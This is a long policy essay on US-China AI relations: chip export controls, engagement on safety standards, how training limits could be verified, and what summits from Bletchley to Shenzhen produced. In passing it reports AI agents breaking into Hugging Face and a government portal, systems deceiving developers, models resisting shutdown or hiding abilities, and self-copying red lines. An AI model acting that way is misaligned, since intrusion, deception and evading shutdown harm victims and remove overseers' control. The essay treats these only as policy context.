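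Huang's argument depends on how many chips China can make. As long as Huawei sells everything it produces, Nvidia's sales add to China's compute and take little business from Huawei. If Chinese factories could meet the country's needs, a ban would deny Chinese developers very little, and Nvidia would still lose its Chinese customers. Selling would then make much more sense, so the controls need regular review even if they are right today.

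### What isolation costs safety

Western testers learn about Chinese AI mainly from open-weight models, published papers and personal contacts. China's own export controls on AI and MiniMax's decision to withhold some of M4's abilities give them less to examine. American restrictions may have encouraged this secrecy, but a company whose model can break encryption has good reason to hold it back anyway. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's risk assessment while American chip controls were in force, so chip controls alone evidently do not prevent such openness. Bans on visas and joint research do more damage because they keep apart people who would warn each other of dangers they noticed.

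The controls have clearly reduced trust somewhat. *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security to interfere in technology trade, and that Beijing promised to take any necessary countermeasures. Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, noted that a deadline for a minerals deal was also approaching. A quarrel over chips could therefore spread to other trade. TC260 already lists foreign export controls as an AI safety risk. An American official who proposes a joint slowdown will have to explain why it is not another attempt to hold China back.

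It is less certain whether isolation makes China race harder. Some people argue that a very large American lead would frighten Beijing into making chips its first priority, so the United States should sell China enough chips to keep the lead modest. Astral Codex Ten replies that anyone who believes this can hardly oppose safety rules on the grounds that they shrink the lead. The worry still deserves some weight, because a government that fears losing its chance to compete may take risks it would otherwise avoid. But Anthropic argues that close competition gives developers in both countries a reason to skip safety work, which agrees with the formal models in which races are most dangerous between near equals. For the next few years, chip controls probably reduce China's ability to race more than they increase its desire to. That judgement would change if Chinese chip production grew rapidly.

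### Controls and talks together

Governments have combined technology controls with safety talks before. Throughout the Cold War, the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union while negotiating limits on nuclear weapons with it. In November 2026, the new chip rule came out as Trump left for Asia to see Xi. The two presidents still met in Shenzhen that week and discussed AI, among other subjects.

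Chips that report their location would make smuggling harder, and inspectors could use the same feature to check whether a country was keeping an agreement to limit training. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and also supports safety talks with Chinese experts. It thinks these talks go best when the United States is far ahead.

Chip controls and safety talks conflict when chips become something to trade. Trump relaxed the limits on the H200 after one summit and tightened other limits just before another, and Reuters notes that he often threatens Beijing with technology measures ahead of such meetings. Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that the controls are negotiable and withhold safety commitments until Washington offers chips in return. If Washington did so, it would give up the advantage that gives it room to slow down. Officials could avoid this by stating which controls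 are permanent and keeping those out of the talks.

The limits on renting create another conflict, because they lower Chinese developers' total compute but also move more of what remains out of Western sight. An American chip in a Malaysian data centre is easier to monitor than a Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia. The data centre's operator knows roughly how much computing a customer uses, can report a very large training run and can cut the customer off. Under the November rule, officials will consider licences case by case, so as a compromise they could approve some rentals on condition that the operator reports large training runs.

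The case for keeping China out of the bodies that write safety tests is much weaker. A shared method for checking whether a model can help someone make a pathogen gives a Chinese developer no chips and little knowledge of how to build a better model. Many of the strongest downloadable models are Chinese, and people in Europe and America run them. If China and the West develop separate tests, a Chinese model could pass at home without being checked for what matters most to its users abroad.

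## The case for engaging China on safety standards, and the case against

Western governments and China could let their scientists share findings, agree on a shared test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, or go much further and let each other's inspectors into their data centres. The benefits and dangers of these steps differ so much that it makes little sense to be for or against engagement in general.

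| Degree of engagement | What the two sides do | What each gives up | Checking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific exchange | Researchers meet, publish together and compare findings on safety | Some knowledge | None |
| Incident notification | Each government warns the other of dangerous accidents | Some secrecy | Little |
| Common testing standards | Both test models for the same dangers in the same way | Some control over their own rules | Some, if results are to count abroad |
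| Checked limits on development | Both cap or halt some kinds of training and let the other verify it | Speed, and secrets about their data centres | A great deal |

In September 2026 the United States proposed that the US and Chinese governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security, Roytburg reports. That week Amodei suggested to the UN Security Council that countries start with promises they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and after that a global alert system. Alerts could well come first, since a government can send a warning without allowing inspections.

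*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the strictest kind of agreement. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research, while people kept using the AI they have now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, examines a milder agreement that would not limit capabilities. Each country would only have to declare very large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them.

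The argument for engagement has four premises:

1. Some harms from AI cross borders, whoever causes them.
2. Some safety knowledge and rules help both sides without changing who is ahead.
3. Each side can check the other's commitments, or would keep them out of self-interest.
4. China is willing to take part.

Scientific exchange can be worthwhile even if verification is impossible and Beijing takes little interest, but the case for a joint limit on training depends on all four premises.

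### Harms that cross borders

A virus that someone designs with a Chinese model can spread to Europe, and an AI system that escapes from an American laboratory can break into computers anywhere. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face also got into an Australian government portal. The Institute for Progress (IFP) thinks developers may be getting at least ten times as much out of the same training compute each year, so dangerous abilities that only a few companies have now will eventually reach many others. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* suggests that the abilities of Claude Mythos "spooked officials" in Washington into opening a dialogue with China.

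Sceptics can accept all this and still prefer to act alone. A government can make its own companies secure their models, repair its own networks and screen orders for synthetic DNA without asking Beijing. Some cross-border harm is also deliberate, and China does not want to prevent its own state hackers from breaking into American companies.

Acting alone protects a hospital's computers quite well, but it does little about a pathogen released abroad. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that when carelessness anywhere could arm terrorists or release an uncontrolled system, a country that is careful by itself may fall behind while hardly reducing the risk. Safety talks probably won't stop deliberate attacks by states. They make most sense for accidents, and for criminals and terrorists whom both governments fear. The United States and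 China have already agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency, according to Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*

### What rivals can share

Bucknall and his co-authors consider four ways joint safety work could go wrong. It could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets about other technology, or give the partner a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then assess four kinds of work for these risks.

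| Kind of work | Example | What could leak or go wrong | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Proving how much compute a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and its weaknesses; a partner hides a flaw that lets it cheat | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Little, though politics can distort the text | Less challenging |
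| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build stronger models | More challenging |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of hacking ability | Ways of getting more out of a model; what a country knows about its own weak points | More challenging |

Evaluations can directly reveal ways to make models more capable. To find out how dangerous a model is, testers have to get its best performance, and the techniques they use can also improve the model in ordinary use. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. Developers who want a model to be better at hacking can also use a good test of that ability as a target.

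Safety research can have the same effect. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, makes models both safer and more capable. But a method of proving how much compute someone used does not help anyone build a better model. An agreement on what an incident report should contain does not either, because both sides can write it from what they already know.

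These distinctions might be hard to maintain in a real negotiation. A protocol for testing hacking ability is of little use unless it specifies how hard the testers must try, and that means disclosing sensitive techniques. Negotiators could instead require each country's testers to use the best techniques they have, without revealing them. But then the results would be hard to compare, since the country with better techniques would find more danger in the same model. Bucknall and colleagues also rank the kinds of cooperation by risk, without assessing how much good each would do.

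Scientific exchange is already extensive. American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries, and in 2017 China overtook Britain as the main foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers. Exchange has also advanced AI capabilities. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced deep residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Developers in both countries benefited, so whether this counts for or against such ties depends on whether one worries more about China's progress or about AI progress in general.

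### How a country could check the other's promises

Some promises need no inspectors because each side would keep them anyway. For example, a government whose AI has escaped onto foreign networks has good reason to say so quickly, before the affected country mistakes the accident for an attack. It has much less reason to report an accident that nobody abroad would notice.

A promise to limit training is harder to trust because the side that cheats could get ahead. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips running for months, and inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can find data or ideas. They have to check that declared training runs are what the developer says they are, and that there are no undeclared ones. For declared runs, the check could work like this:

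1. Each country lists its AI data centres. Foreign inspectors visit them to count chips and look for tampering, an arrangement that MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares with the START treaty on nuclear weapons.
2. While training a model, the developer regularly saves a copy of it and records a digital fingerprint of the data and code. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the files, but it stops matching them if the developer alters them later.
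3. Inspectors pick stretches of the training at random and rerun them on a small cluster that both sides trust. If a rerun does not lead to the next saved copy, something in the record is probably false.
4. Meters measure the data centre's electricity use, and devices on the cables record what passes between chips. If the declared work explains only part of this activity, the chips have been doing something else.

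Inspectors can check a training run by repeating only part of it. If one stretch in 20 is false and they rerun 60 chosen at random, they have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one false one. The same records can show that the model a company tested for dangerous abilities is the one it later released. Baker and colleagues would add security features inside the chips, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work, so that a cheat would have to defeat several methods at once.

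### What nobody can verify yet

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Baker and his co-authors say many of the technologies still have to be built, or tested against determined cheats. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, a 2026 paper, proposes a device for recording the traffic in a data centre, but so far offers only a schematic design. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as ready to use, although they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

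Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that governments could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. They expect much less progress on AI weapons, since armed forces are unlikely to let a rival examine the software in their drones.

Limits on research are also hard to verify, because experiments need fewer chips than a full training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explains that inspectors might catch a forbidden method when a developer uses it in a large monitored run, but would miss it if the developer did both the research and the training in secret.

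That makes hidden data centres the weakest point. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. It also reports that Epoch AI has located the buildings housing 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A serious search would find more, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and traced more than three-quarters of all the chips to an owner.

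The problem gets worse as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today. If developers need only a tenth as many each year, the pace IFP thinks possible, 10,000 will be enough in a year and 1,000 in two. Satellites could start to miss a forbidden project after about a year. If efficiency only triples each year, satellites would be useful for about two years.

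New chips are easier to track because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track each chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. But they do not examine how two rivals would check each other, and China would also have to accept monitoring of its own chip factories.

Inspection also reveals secrets. A monitor who can tell whether a training run stayed below a limit may also learn how fast a country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor arms control agreements, but Daley warns that the same tools would let a monitor infer more from whatever data it receives. The inspected country would then share less, the other country would become more suspicious and ask for more, and an agreement could become harder to reach as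 the technology improved. Daley wants monitoring systems that pass on only the evidence of compliance, but says nobody has shown that this can work against a hostile state.

For now, then, the premise that each side can check the other holds for modest agreements and fails for strict limits on development.

### Whether China is a willing partner

The Carnegie Endowment saw promise in the China AI Safety and Development Association, a body that Chinese experts set up to take part in international discussions of frontier risks. Carnegie wrote in June 2025 that these experts seemed "genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risks" and might be influencing the country's leaders. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, argued before the September 2026 talks that the two countries should discuss loss of control and the pace of development. It did not expect a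 treaty, but thought it would be more foolish not to find out whether China was serious.

Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* that China uses AI governance to win goodwill in developing countries and to spread rules that suit Chinese companies. Chinese models would be easier to sell in countries that copied those rules, while American companies would face higher costs and awkward political choices. They also say that China's rules are meant above all to protect the regime. A safety benchmark from CAICT, the government think tank, includes questions on territorial sovereignty and national policy.

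Another Carnegie Endowment analysis, from May 2026, also says that Beijing wants to reshape global rules around its "state-centric governance vision". China's partners also connect safety with access to technology. At the Security Council in September, Pakistan's foreign minister warned against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Talks on pathogen tests could therefore turn to export controls.

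This evidence shows that China would try to gain from engagement, as the United States would, but not that every agreement would be bad. The rules that Wong and Fedasiuk fear are mostly about what a chatbot may write and how companies register it. A test of whether a chatbot will help someone make biological weapons needs none of those rules. Even so, Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to take part in multilateral bodies and shape the rules, because otherwise China will write them without it.

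A stronger reason for doubt is that China has used talks as leverage. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. It could do the same with AI, which would harm a treaty that depended on regular inspections far more than an exchange of papers. It is also not yet known whether China would admit inspectors.

### What a safety standard contains and who writes it

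A standard is an agreed way of doing something, written precisely enough that different people get the same result. The internet works because computers follow the same rules for exchanging data. The Carnegie Endowment calls such standards "effectively public goods" because they make trade and communication cheaper for everyone.

A standard for testing whether a model helps people make pathogens would have to specify:

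- which models developers must test, and when;
- what tasks to set, and how hard testers must try to get around the safeguards;
- what to compare the results with, such as the work of people who have only a search engine;
- what score obliges the developer to add protections or delay release;
- what to record, and who checks it.

The third and fourth items are the hardest to settle because scientists still disagree about how to measure danger and governments disagree about how much to accept.

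The main international forum for AI standards is a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, two bodies in which national standards organisations vote. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001 of 2023, describes how an organisation should manage AI risks but sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. National institutes such as CAISI and its British counterpart do most of the work on tests for frontier models. They cooperate through an international network that China does not belong to. In Europe, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing the technical standards for the AI Act, and a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. Neither China nor the United States has a vote there. For general-purpose models, the EU relies for now on a code of practice that independent experts drafted in 2025.

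China is already a member of ISO and the IEC, so the West cannot easily keep it out. The joint committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. Membership matters commercially because countries are supposed to base their technical regulations on international standards under World Trade Organization rules. According to Bucknall and his co-authors, China has used these rules to justify imposing standards on foreign companies that Chinese firms had pushed through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. They consider such misuse uncommon and say that the most influential standards bodies still work well.

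The main choice is whether to include China in the network of national institutes. Without it, members can agree faster, share sensitive findings and set stricter tests. But Chinese developers would have less reason to run those tests, and the spread of cheap Chinese models could establish Chinese standards abroad whatever the network decided. Including China would let members compare results on the models that much of the world uses, but talks would be slower and members would face pressure to weaken the text of any agreement.

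IFP recommends that the network cooperate with China on risk guidelines and verification methods, although it also wants much tighter chip controls. Members could keep the most sensitive work to themselves. For example, they might publish the method and pass mark for a biological test and leave each country to write its own secret questions. That would keep dangerous knowledge out of the talks, but each country would have to trust that the other's questions were as hard as its own.

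### Four precedents from the Cold War

The hotline between Washington and Moscow shows how little trust some agreements need. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive, so in 1963 their governments set up a direct teletype link. It limited no weapons and required no inspections, and both sides wanted it to work. The leaders used it during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 to avoid misunderstanding each other's naval movements. An incident channel for AI would resemble it closely, but it would work only if both sides answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

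In the early 1960s the United States also helped the Soviet Union directly by sharing the basic design of permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so Americans were safer if Soviet weapons had locks too. Bucknall and colleagues add that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. This is a good precedent for sharing a simple way to keep an AI system from copying itself without permission, but not for sharing safety methods that nobody can explain without describing how a company trains its models.

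The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the critics' best example. It banned an entire class of weapons but provided no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed tainted meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Daley explains that verification was so difficult because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents, and companies do not want inspectors to see their processes. Governments later tried to negotiate an inspection system but failed.

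In AI research, too, the same chips and staff can do both permitted and forbidden work. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need conspicuous buildings and a lot of power. The convention is therefore strong evidence against trusting an unverified promise to stop certain research, but weaker evidence against a limit on large runs. The convention harmed the United States less than it might have, because President Nixon had already given up biological weapons in 1969 for America's own reasons. An unverified promise does the least damage to a country that would have wanted to keep its side anyway.

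In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union also tried to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a full ban needed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington asked for seven. They never agreed, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. Daley stresses that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government would accept, not scientific ones. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise treat any imaginable way of cheating as proof that verification is impossible. But the partial treaty still ended most nuclear tests in the atmosphere, so governments can start with what they are able to check.

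### Before or after a larger lead

People who favour engagement disagree about when it would work best. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts now, but thinks the talks are most likely to succeed while the United States has "a large capabilities advantage". The leading country has more influence over the terms and more time to spend on safety, so Anthropic prioritises securing a lead of 12 to 24 months.

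The main objection is that a country far ahead has little reason to bind itself to safety rules. Daley expects mutual monitoring to appeal most when neither side is sure that a lead will last. If a lead could become permanent, warning the rival of each large training run would only weaken the leader's position. A country far behind may also refuse, because it may see the rules as a way to keep it behind and cannot be sure that the leader will respect them once the leader no longer needs them.

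IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the argument that China would sabotage American data centres with cyberattacks or missiles if it expected an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. For this to happen, Chinese leaders would have to believe that superintelligence is possible and recognise in advance that it was coming.

Nuclear history mostly supports the objectors. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were in place. The two countries did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972, when their forces were roughly equal. Anthropic's defenders can reply that the Soviet Union could build its own bomb, while China might stay behind for as long as it lacked advanced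 chips. Even then, pressure would be more likely to make China sign an agreement reluctantly than comply with it honestly, and strict limits require compliance as well as a signature.

How much the size of the lead matters probably depends on the degree of engagement. A hotline is useful whether the lead is large or small. Common tests of AI models for pathogen risks are also useful whoever leads, because a terrorist can use either country's models. The size of the lead matters mainly for limits on development, where each side has the most to lose.

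IFP wants the United States to extend its lead to more than two years if possible, while using the dialogue with China to align guidelines and discuss which verification technologies each side would accept. China might not cooperate while the United States was trying to push it further behind. But delaying work on verification is risky whatever China's attitude. If verification takes five years to develop, as Harack and colleagues suggest it might, a government that started only after gaining a lead of 12 to 24 months could lose that lead before it could verify compliance with any limit.

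## What talks with China have produced so far

Governments have discussed AI safety with China since 2023, and none of the resulting agreements has yet required inspections. Such talks can produce statements of what governments believe or intend. They can also produce working message channels, with people at both ends who know what to send and how to respond, or checked limits, which are restrictions that each side can confirm the other is keeping.

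### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and invited China, despite objections from some British politicians. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, but set no tests, thresholds or duties. On the second day a smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before and after release.

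The declaration did lead to some shared work. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs an international report on AI safety that grew out of the summit. About 30 governments, including China's, nominated experts to advise on it, and the first full edition came out in January 2025.

Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials would hold talks on AI. The first meeting took place six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. They issued no joint statement. By their own accounts, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The two sides did not meet again in this format before Biden left office.

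The most specific promise of the Biden years came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published this in their own accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, but China had not. The Lima promise covers only the decision itself, so a government could keep it and still let AI interpret radar warnings or recommend a strike to a leader with ten minutes to decide. Neither side can check what the other's command system does.

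France and India co-hosted the Paris summit of February 2025, and China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vance used his speech to attack excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security. The British criticism had some merit, since the statement was weaker on catastrophic risk than the Bletchley Declaration. Refusing to sign did very little harm to safety, but it allowed China to present itself as the more cooperative of the two leading AI powers.

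### The Washington texts

Under Trump, the talks resumed through trade officials. Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York in September 2026, shortly before Xi's state visit. China's commerce ministry then announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Under this arrangement, senior officials who meet often conduct the dialogue, and AI safety is on the same agenda as tariffs, where either side can trade it for something else.

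On the morning of the 24 September White House summit, Roytburg reports, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" Hours later, Xi stood next to him and said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control.

Over the next two days the governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

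| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the talks** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| **Purpose** | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **Channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| **Meaning of "incident"** | Not defined | Not defined |

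The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the State Council kept "AI" throughout. The difference probably doesn't affect what the dialogue covers. The lack of a definition of when to use the channel is more serious. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other.

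Several events that the channel might be for show how much the two governments left open:

- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. No Chinese victim is known, but the same agents could have reached a Chinese network.
- MiniMax found that its model M4 could break some modern encryption schemes. That is a dangerous ability, but nobody had used it to cause harm.
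- A criminal might download a Chinese open-weight model and attack an American hospital with it. Beijing might not know, and might not consider itself responsible.
- Hackers working for one government might steal a model from the other country. The thief's government would have to report itself.

A channel for accidents would cover only the first of these. Extending it to dangerous discoveries would cover the second, but would require each country to tell its rival what its newest models can do. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports his argument and adds that neither government has said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

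Chinese officials seem to have known that the agreement was unfinished. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, reported that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to discuss specifics in November. Its article *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed that they first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side failed to report. This plan is more detailed than any that either government has published, but it is a media account's list of possible topics and doesn't commit either government to anything.

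The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). On the day that article appeared, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua, 2026, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*). This disagreement need not stop the two governments from warning each other about accidents.

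### Three accounts of Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, before the next summit, Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's public summary of the plans mentioned neither subject.

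Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. Accounts differ on what they agreed about AI.

Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). He told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but admitted that "we didn't get into the definition" (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The same day, he told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

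Bessent was more definite the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. Later in the interview, he said only that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. The first version would stop an armed drone from choosing its own target, and might even affect missile defences that fire automatically because humans react too slowly. The second would allow both, provided a person had ordered the operation. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

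China's written account does not mention guardrails or military decisions. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's own view, not as something the two leaders agreed on. It does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations between the two countries, so Chinese officials were willing to publish agreements they thought they had made.

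Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) confirms that Bessent's version appeared in no written statement after the talks. Bessent may have described a real understanding that Beijing preferred not to publish, but either government could later deny it or interpret it more narrowly. The Lima promise covered only nuclear weapons, but it is firmer because both governments wrote it down in nearly the same words.

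### The November round

Neither government appears to have announced that the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. As of 17 November, they had not given a date for it. A week later, five days after the Shenzhen summit, Abiri wrote in the Chinese magazine *Caixin* that the next round was still due that month, and suggested that it should discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

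The officials may have met quietly, as China's commerce ministry disclosed the September dialogue only afterwards. Or Bessent may regard the Shenzhen summit as the exchange that the White House promised "by November". Otherwise, the dialogue has missed its first deadline. The Geneva talks also ended after one meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could easily make up for the delay if both wanted to.

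### What Chinese and Western scientists have endorsed

Scientists have agreed on far more than governments have. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in Britain in October 2023, bring together senior Western researchers such as Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese ones such as Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five "red lines" that no AI system should cross:

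- copying or improving itself without explicit human approval and help;
- taking actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially helping people to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carrying out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or comparable harm;
- consistently misleading its designers or regulators about whether it could cross any of the other lines.

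At a meeting in Venice that September, the participants called AI safety a global public good and asked governments to prepare for emergencies together. They also wanted developers to show that a model was safe once its abilities passed certain thresholds, and they asked for funding for verification research. In Shanghai in July 2025, they warned that some systems already showed signs of deceiving their developers, and they called for red lines that governments could verify.

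The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 is a list of research priorities. More than 100 researchers from 11 countries contributed to it, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Tsinghua. It divides the work into building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It also identifies research that competitors would have reason to share because it would make everyone safer. The consensus does not oblige any government or company to pay for the research or use its results.

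These documents show that Chinese and Western experts can describe the same dangers in the same terms. That removes a common objection to official talks, that the two sides mean entirely different things by AI safety. But the scientists had no power to enforce their red lines, and developers have probably crossed at least one. The Beijing statement covered what systems are able to do, and two OpenAI models have taken over the British testers' hardest simulated network. OpenAI released both anyway, with safeguards it considered sufficient.

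It is harder to tell whether the scientists have influenced their governments. Like the scientists in Shanghai, TC260's 2026 framework discusses models that resist shutdown or hide their abilities. TC260's members may have learned about these dangers from the dialogues, from published research or from testing their own models.

### Wider forums

China has put more effort than the United States into broad international bodies. Wong and Fedasiuk report that it announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, a plan to help other countries build AI capacity in 2024 and an action plan in 2025. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg, it appeals to developing countries by offering to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate it. A membership organisation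 can last longer than a summit, but this one seems designed mainly to spread AI and win friends for China. It could still improve safety if its members adopted common tests for the Chinese open-weight models many of them use.

The United States has moved the other way. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and his administration has asked the G20 not to govern it, according to Stan. The day after his speech, the UN Security Council heard from Amodei, Altman and Bengio, who all wanted governments to cooperate on AI's dangers. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, disagreed about the greatest danger, telling the council he worried more about a few companies and countries controlling AI. The session publicized these proposals but made none of them binding.

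Some governments have gone ahead without the United States or China. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign either. The call could improve warnings between companies even if governments do nothing, because some of the leading developers signed it, but it gives Chinese developers no reason to take part.

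Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). China says it wants the UN to lead, so it may welcome a framework, but it has not said whether it would accept independent oversight. The Trump administration has already rejected most of what Guterres asked for.

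Since 2023, governments have reached agreements that were either widely signed or specific, but seldom both. At Bletchley, China and the United States signed the vague declaration, while a group without China made the more practical agreement on testing. The nuclear promise in Lima is the main exception, though it involved only two countries and one narrow decision.

### Which results exist

| Kind of result | What exists in early December 2026 | What is missing |
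|---|---|---|
| **Words** | The Bletchley and Paris statements, the Lima promise on nuclear weapons, and spoken accounts of Shenzhen | Agreed meanings for "guardrails", "human control" and "major military operation" |
| **Channels** | A US-China dialogue that has met once, and an agreement to create an incident channel | Named staff, a threshold for alerts and a duty to respond |
| **Checked limits** | None | A limit both sides accept, and a way to verify it |

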